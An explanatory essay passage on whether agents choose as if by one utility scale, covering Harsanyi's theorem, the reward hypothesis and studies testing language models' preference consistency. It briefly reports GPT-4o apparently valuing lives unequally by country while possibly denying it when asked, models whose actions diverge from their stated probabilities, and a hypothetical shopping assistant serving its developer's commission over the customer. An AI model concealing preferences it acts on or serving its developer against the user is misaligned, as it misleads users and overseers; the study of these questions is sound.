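
Wei Dai and other commenters on *A fungibility theorem* also pointed out that the weights depend on the chosen outcome, so an agent whose choices are all efficient may need different weights for different sets of options.

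Suppose a clinic manager wants his clinic to see both children and adults. On Monday he has 10 hours, and every patient takes one hour. On Tuesday he has 12 hours, but a different doctor needs two hours for each child. Each day, the manager multiplies the number of children by the number of adults and picks the plan with the highest product. This is a simple version of a rule economists use for bargaining.

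| | Children | Adults | Adults given up for each extra child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | |

Each day's plan is efficient, because the clinic can't see another child that day without seeing fewer adults. Monday's plan maximises the number of adults plus the number of children, while Tuesday's maximises the number of adults plus twice the number of children. No fixed weights would make him prefer each day's plan to every alternative that day.

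But if the manager cares about the totals for both days, he is wasting appointments by applying his rule to each day separately. He could see 10 children on Monday and 12 adults on Tuesday, which is two more children and one more adult than he sees now. Any fixed rate between one and two adults per child would lead him to this plan. So would his own rule if he applied it to the two days together, since 10 × 12 is the highest product available.

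The manager might have a good reason to do that. If adults with urgent problems can't wait until Tuesday, seeing only children on Monday would be a mistake. An adult appointment on Monday is then a different good from one on Tuesday, and he can reasonably value them differently.

A commenter on the post also asked why an agent should use the weights at all. A bargaining rule can pick an efficient outcome without them, and someone can then work out which weights would make that outcome score highest. Giving those weights to a second program would only produce the same choice again. So an efficient choice doesn't show that the agent contains the weights or used them to choose.

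The weights also depend on beliefs. Suppose the manager planned for both days on Sunday, when he thought the Tuesday doctor would be fast, but by Monday he had learned that she was slow. The best rate given his Sunday beliefs may differ from the best rate given what he knows on Monday. The post doesn't specify which beliefs he should use.

### When no weights fit

An efficient outcome may not maximise any weighted sum if the feasible set isn't convex. Suppose a council can build one clinic for two villages.

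| Site | Lives saved each year in Ashby | Lives saved each year in Burton | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Burton | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Halfway | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The halfway site is efficient, because each of the other two is worse for one village. But if the council gives Ashby a weight of *w* and Burton 1 − *w*, the three sites score 4*w*, 4(1 − *w*) and 1.8. Since *w* and 1 − *w* can't both be below a half, one of the other two sites always scores at least 2, so the halfway site never wins.

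The halfway site wins if the council maximises the number of lives saved in the worse-off village. The council is still using a single scale, since it gives every site one number and always picks the highest. But it has no fixed rate of exchange between lives in Ashby and lives in Burton. If Ashby is worse off, only an extra life saved in Ashby raises the score, and if Burton is worse off, only an extra life saved in Burton does.

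Choosing between Ashby and Burton by coin toss would save an expected two lives a year in each village. If the council cares only about expected lives saved, the toss is better than the halfway site for both villages, and the exception no longer applies. If it cares about the actual outcome in the worse-off village, the toss doesn't help, because one village will have no lives saved however the coin lands. A mobile clinic that alternated yearly between the villages would save an average of two lives a year in each over time, so a council that cared about long-run totals would prefer it to the halfway site.

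### Harsanyi's theorem for one agent's goals

A theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gives weights that stay the same for every set of options. Harsanyi used it to combine the interests of different people, but it also applies to the different goals of one agent. It has three premises:

1. Each goal has a utility scale that ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
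2. The agent's overall ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for every goal, the agent is indifferent between them. If one is better for some goal and at least as good for the rest, the agent prefers it.

The theorem's conclusion is that the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of her utilities for the separate goals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the theorem in a blog post, *Harsanyi's trick*, with someone choosing a holiday by its distance and length. Let *r* be her utility for distance and *d* her utility for length, each from 0 to 1, and let *U*(*r*, *d*) be her overall utility, with *U*(0, 0) = 0. The following proof simplifies one in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), where the example is dividing fruit between two people.

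- Compare two coin tosses. The "together" toss gives her (*r*, *d*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The "apart" toss gives her (*r*, 0) on heads and (0, *d*) on tails. Both give her an even chance of *r* for distance and an even chance of *d* for length, so premise 3 makes her indifferent between them.
- By premise 2, the two tosses must have the same average utility, so *U*(*r*, *d*) = *U*(*r*, 0) + *U*(0, *d*).
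- By premise 1, a utility of *r* for distance is as good for that goal as a chance *r* of the maximum and otherwise nothing. It follows that *U*(*r*, 0) = *r* × *U*(1, 0). In the same way, *U*(0, *d*) = *d* × *U*(0, 1).

Her overall utility is therefore *r* × *U*(1, 0) + *d* × *U*(0, 1). The weights are her utilities for two particular holidays, so they don't change when the travel agent offers new holidays. But the theorem, unlike the result for convex sets, assumes that the agent already has a complete ranking and maximises expected utility.

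The argument relies most on Premise 3, which prevents her from caring whether good things come together. In Schwarz's example, (1, 0) is a trip of 10,000 kilometres followed by an immediate return, and (0, 1) is a month at home. Someone who wants a long holiday far away would much prefer a coin flip between that holiday and nothing to a coin flip between a pointless flight and a month at home, but Premise 3 requires her to be indifferent between the two gambles.

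The council that maximises lives saved in the worse-off village also violates premise 3. It scores each outcome by the number of people saved in that village. An even chance of saving four people in both villages or nobody in either therefore has an average score of 2, while an even chance of saving four only in Ashby or four only in Burton has an average score of 0, even though each village has the same chances in both lotteries. The council can still satisfy premise 2 by ranking every lottery by its average score.

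Schwarz calls the theorem a trick because each premise looks harmless, but together they rule out any such interaction between goals. A reader replied that any proof could then be called a trick. The proof is indeed valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is easy to reject for goals within one agent, because goals have no interests of their own that the agent might neglect by caring about how they fit together. The premise is more plausible for separate people, since it then means that a choice that doesn't affect anyone's prospects makes no moral difference.

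The economist Peter Diamond objected to premise 2 in 1967, arguing that it can be better to toss a coin for something than to simply give it to one person. If two patients need the same liver equally, a weighted sum with equal weights assigns the same value to tossing a coin as to giving the liver to the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer must reject independence or count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

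### Reward as a single number

Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, who build software agents that learn from numerical rewards, make a similar assumption about goals. The computer scientist Richard Sutton states in his *reward hypothesis* that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is true, one reward function can set the rate of exchange between all the agent's goals at every step.

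*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what an agent's preferences must be like for this to be possible. It starts with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history has a utility *u*, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to *u*. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes it hard to compute and gives nothing a fixed value.

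A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that one exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth condition. Take any two histories A and B, and put the same step *t* at the start of both. The difference in worth between them must shrink by a factor γ(*t*), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*. If γ(*t*) is 1, the difference stays the same, so the agent must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

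- *t* followed by A, or B alone
- *t* followed by B, or A alone

Under all five conditions, the utility of a history that starts with *t* and continues with *h* is

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for *t*.

Suppose a guard should vary her route, so north followed by south is better than north twice, and south followed by north is better than south twice. However the two routes rank on their own, putting the same route before both can reverse the ranking or break a tie, so the fifth condition fails. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks of this kind that no Markov reward can express. Adding memory can often fix the problem. If today's observation includes yesterday's route, the reward for today's step can depend on both.

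A reward can also depend on hunger or thirst if the agent observes them, so the theorem allows the rate of exchange between food and water to change with the agent's state. It requires only that the same rule sets the rate each time.

More memory doesn't help with every goal. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to carry as many passengers as possible while averaging no more than 10 units of energy an hour.

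| Plan | Passengers an hour | Energy an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 10 |
| Fast | 10 | 12 |
| Parked | 0 | 8 |

The company prefers slow to fast, because fast breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed with an even chance of staying parked, the slow mixture averages two passengers and 9 units of energy, and the fast mixture averages five passengers and 10 units. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers the fast mixture. This reversal violates independence, which requires that adding the same chance of staying parked to both plans doesn't change which one the company prefers. No expected reward can therefore represent this goal.

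Caring about risk also causes trouble, because an agent's best choice can then depend on what it received earlier. In another of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second policy.

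Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth condition and say that a richer description of the state resolves it. That works for this example, but a penalty on variance can also break independence, and no added memory restores it. An agent that subtracts three times the variance from the mean prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. If each option instead has an even chance of being replaced by 5, the agent prefers the second option.

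Their paper shows that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the five conditions, but leaves open whether every reasonable goal satisfies them.

### Is one number enough?

In 2021 Sutton and three colleagues went further and proposed that reward maximisation is enough to explain intelligence in general. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents have several goals, and that turning several scores into one number (*scalarization*) limits what an agent can do. They prefer agents that receive a separate reward for each goal.

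They argue that no weighted sum can pick outcomes like the halfway clinic. This is a good objection to fixed weights but a weaker one to single numbers, because a designer could reward an agent for the number of lives saved in the worse-off village. They also cite lexical rankings, like the goat's ranking of water and hay, which no single number can represent when amounts vary continuously. Bowling and colleagues accept that separate rewards can express more goals than a single reward, but point out that each additional goal violates at least one of the conditions they set. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent has to satisfy those conditions, and it is hard to see what the goat wastes by violating continuity.

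Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even if the brain has something like a common currency, its exchange rate with hunger, thirst and other drives depends on context. This counts against permanent weights but is compatible with a reward that depends on the agent's state.

Their practical argument for separate rewards doesn't depend on any of this. An agent that has learned about each goal separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change, like the goat with separate values for food and water. It may also notice when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system that has never weighed an animal's safety against production could recognise this and ask a person what to do. A system with fixed weights for everything would choose using those weights, even though possibly nobody had thought about the trade-off they imply.

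### Four conditions for a single rate

The hospital can't use different prices for a life without wasting money, because its decisions meet four conditions. Each condition has exceptions.

- **The decisions share resources.** Suppose a donor gives $10 million that the hospital may spend only on transplants. The hospital can use it to save one person or nobody, so it loses nothing by paying far more per life there than in the emergency department.
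- **The outcomes add up.** Suppose a shopper buys left gloves at one stall and right gloves at another. What a left glove is worth to her depends on how many right gloves she has, so she can sensibly pay $10 for one left glove and refuse to pay anything for the next.
- **One evaluation applies to the whole policy.** The candidate with part-time offers from two universities might give up $1,000 for a higher rank at one and refuse to give up $500 for the same rank at the other. If she judges the two jobs together, by her total pay and how many senior posts she holds, she has wasted $500. If she wants prestige from one job and only money from the other, she hasn't.
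- **Mixtures are possible, and the agent cares about their averages.** The council can build only one clinic. It can toss a coin to choose the village, but if it wants to save lives in both villages, it should build halfway between them, which no fixed rate of exchange would recommend.

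## Do language models choose as if they had one scale?

A *language model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Researchers can give a model thousands of choices at little cost, and can start a new conversation for each one so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. This makes it much easier to check whether a model's choices fit one scale than whether a rat's or a student's do. The choices are usually hypothetical, though, so a model that chooses a kayak over a horse doesn't receive either.

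### Fitting a utility scale to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, as well as open models of many sizes from families such as Llama and Qwen.

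There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them, favouring pairs that seemed close in utility. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a noisy utility scale, on which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and its own amount of noise σ(*x*):

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)),

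where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

This formula is more flexible than the logistic rule because the noise can differ between outcomes. It can reproduce Savage's example of the boy, the pony and the two bicycles. Suppose the better bicycle has an average utility of 0.13, the pony 0 and the ordinary bicycle −0.13, with noise of 1 for the pony and 0.05 for each bicycle. The boy then chooses the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time, and the pony over the ordinary bicycle also 55%, but he almost always chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one.

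A formula this flexible may fit the choices used to build it without predicting any others. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested each scale on choices they had held back, and found that accuracy rose steadily with model size. Cycles also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% when a coin toss decides each pair.

This is good evidence that the larger models' choices nearly fit one ranking of these outcomes. It is weaker evidence about the distances between outcomes on a utility scale, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's choice, however strong the preference was. The evidence on distances comes from lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes.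 The difference shrank as models became more capable.

The researchers also used the fitted scales to calculate exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it may deny this preference if asked directly. They calculated the rate from curves of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*, fitted to the utility of *N* lives from each country, rather than by offering the model the trade.

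Such curves don't always imply a fixed rate. Suppose the utility of *N* lives is ln *N* + 2.3 for Japan and 1.2 ln *N* for the United States. One Japanese life is then worth about seven American lives, but ten Japanese lives are worth only about 46.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models use these scales. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In larger models, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity also predicted its choices nearly as well as the fitted scale did. Like the activity of neurons that track the worth of juice, this activity carries information about the choices, but that doesn't show that the model uses a utility scale to make them.

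### What "A" or "B" can hide

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that two outcomes are equally good or that it hasn't ranked them. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and various amounts of money.

| Amount of money | Choice when the money is option A | Choice when the car is option A |
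|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

They interpret the answers at $3,000 as GPT-4o expressing indifference, so they average the two orders to get a 50–50 preference. Averaging made the fitted scales much better at predicting held-out choices, which suggests that models mostly choose by letter when they don't prefer either outcome.

But GPT-4o could also give these answers if it hadn't ranked the car against $3,000. We can check by raising the offer slightly, as in the small-improvement argument. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose the money in both orders when the offer is $3,100. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, although it prefers $4,000 to $3,000, its preferences have a gap. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to distinguish indifference from a gap, and averaging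 the two orders records both as a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are more complete, but an agent can have complete preferences and still be indifferent between many outcomes.

Changes of wording seem to have had less effect. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each model's fitted utilities stayed similar when the researchers rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, placed them after unrelated software code or added typing errors. The researchers compared whole scales, so some individual answers could still have changed.

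### Small gambles and small improvements

Most sets of three outcomes from such a varied list are probably easy to rank, so options that are close together make a more demanding test. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave Tversky's gambles and some similar ones to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The researchers worded each question in six formats, and in each format a model chose 20 times from every pair, ten times in each order. They tested for majority cycles and for violations of the limit that Regenwetter and colleagues used, which applies even to an agent whose rankings change.

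Of 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them by breaking that limit. Seven of the 11 involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Question format may also have mattered, since six of the 11 used questions that gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions. The base versions, which lack this training, had none. But this doesn't show that the base models ranked the gambles, because a model can pass both tests without comparing them. If it always answers "Gamble 1", it chooses each gamble half the time across the two orders, which is consistent with transitivity.

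Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a test in response to Mazeika and colleagues. They took 100 of the original outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked that the versions were in the right order. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. This produced 3,000 series per model, each comparing seven versions of one outcome with the same alternative.

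If a model's choices fit one scale, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one in the same series. The table gives the percentage of series without such a reversal, and the percentage with a statistically reliable trend in choices across the versions. The researchers ran these models with and without *reasoning*, in which the model works through the question in text before it answers.

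| Model | No reversal, without reasoning | No reversal, with reasoning | Reliable trend, without reasoning | Reliable trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |

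When GPT-5.4 chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, it picked the better one 99% of the time. Yet it sometimes chose a worse version over an alternative and chose that alternative over a better version. Combined with the direct choice of the better version over the worse one, these choices form a cycle.

Part of the reason these results look much worse than a cycle rate below 1% is how the researchers count. A series has six steps from one version to the next, and a reversal at any of them makes the series fail. If reversals at different steps were independent, a pass rate of 80% would mean reversals at about 4% of steps, and a pass rate of 59% would mean reversals at about 8%.

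Ajayi and colleagues argue that the reversals aren't just noise, because models usually gave nearly the same answer each time they faced a pair. But the researchers had set the models to always give their most probable answer, so a model that gives an outcome a 51% probability chooses it every time. If a slightly better version of that outcome gets 49%, the model never chooses it. Some apparently large reversals could therefore be near-ties.

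A series also passes if the version makes no difference to the choice. Someone who would rather save a species than own even the best kayak will pass a test that varies only the kayak's quality. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices also depended relatively little on the version. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of series with a reliable trend. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models responding less to the differences between versions.

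The test still counts against the claim that consistency simply grows with size. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60% of its series without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about protecting species. That finding is less secure because only one of the 100 outcomes concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

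### Lotteries, bets and beliefs

Reasoning also seems to help models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering met these conditions more often. In further tests with reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B nearly always took the option with the higher average payout. But it usually preferred a known 50% chance to a bet with unknown odds, even when the researchers had matched the average payouts.

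A model that works through a question can calculate average payouts, so it may pass these tests by doing arithmetic rather than by using preferences of its own. For example, Tak and colleagues asked the larger Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. It wrote in its reasoning that it had no personal preferences and couldn't receive money, so it should answer "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30.

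Tak and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid. It almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble had a much higher average payout. But such instructions only modestly reduced how often it met the four conditions. So the model's attitude to risk changed a lot while its choices stayed fairly consistent with one another, much as a goat's ranking of food and water can reverse when it becomes thirsty.

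Inconsistent models can also lose money. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone could exploit language models with money pumps and with Dutch books, which use inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. It will spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

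Even if a model's stated probabilities are consistent, it may not act on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with descriptions of patients in four medical settings. A model stated the chance that a patient had a condition in one conversation and chose what to do in another. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether the patient has the condition, also knowing the model's action shouldn't help anyone predict the condition more accurately.

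Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the condition and treats half of them. If 20 of the treated patients have it but only 10 of the other 50 do, the model's actions reflected information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies across several model families, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

The test doesn't require knowing the model's utilities, but it assumes that they depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition. If they could also depend on how the patient is described, any behaviour would fit some utility function, such as one that gives a score of 1 to whatever the agent does.

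### One role at a time

People often give a language model a role, such as a financial adviser or a doctor. It isn't clear that a model's choices should be consistent across roles, so Andrews suggests testing one role at a time. A researcher could tell a model to shop for groceries, vary the prices and its budget, and use Afriat's theorem to check whether one ranking fits its purchases, without needing to know which purchases are right. A model should also give the same answer to different descriptions of the same choice, so Andrews counts disagreements as violations. He also proposes training models to reduce violations.

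The near-perfect scores that Chen and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. They came from budgets with only two goods and relatively few price changes, and Andrews thinks richer tests could reveal more. For choices under uncertainty, he suggests having a model divide a budget among assets that each pay out in only one state of the world. Economists can then test whether one set of beliefs and one utility function for money would explain all its choices. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test on language models.

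Assigning a model a role doesn't guarantee that its choices will be consistent. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced how well models' choices satisfied GARP, the condition in Afriat's theorem. Some models may therefore fail a consistency test even within a single role.

A model's choices might be consistent within each role but inconsistent when a researcher combines them across roles. For example, the model might make the two purchases of apples and pears that no single ranking could explain, but for different clients. If the clients have different tastes, a good assistant should choose this way.

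Such a model would behave as if it had a separate ranking for each role. We could combine these rankings into one larger function by including the role in the description of each option, as we did with the goat's hunger. This function could be tested, because the researcher assigns the role and so knows it before seeing the choice. But choices made within separate roles wouldn't show how a gap between two options in one role compares with a gap in another. They also wouldn't show whether the model has different goals in different roles or the single goal of playing each role well.

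Differences between roles would be costly if the roles served the same purpose and shared a budget, like the hospital's two departments. For example, a company would waste money if the model buying equipment for both its offices paid $80 to save an hour of work in one but refused to pay $50 to save an hour in the other.

Andrews cautions that a model can be perfectly consistent and still pursue a terrible objective. For example, a shopping assistant could choose whichever groceries earned its developer the most commission. If every product paid some commission, the assistant's purchases could satisfy GARP even if they served the customer badly.
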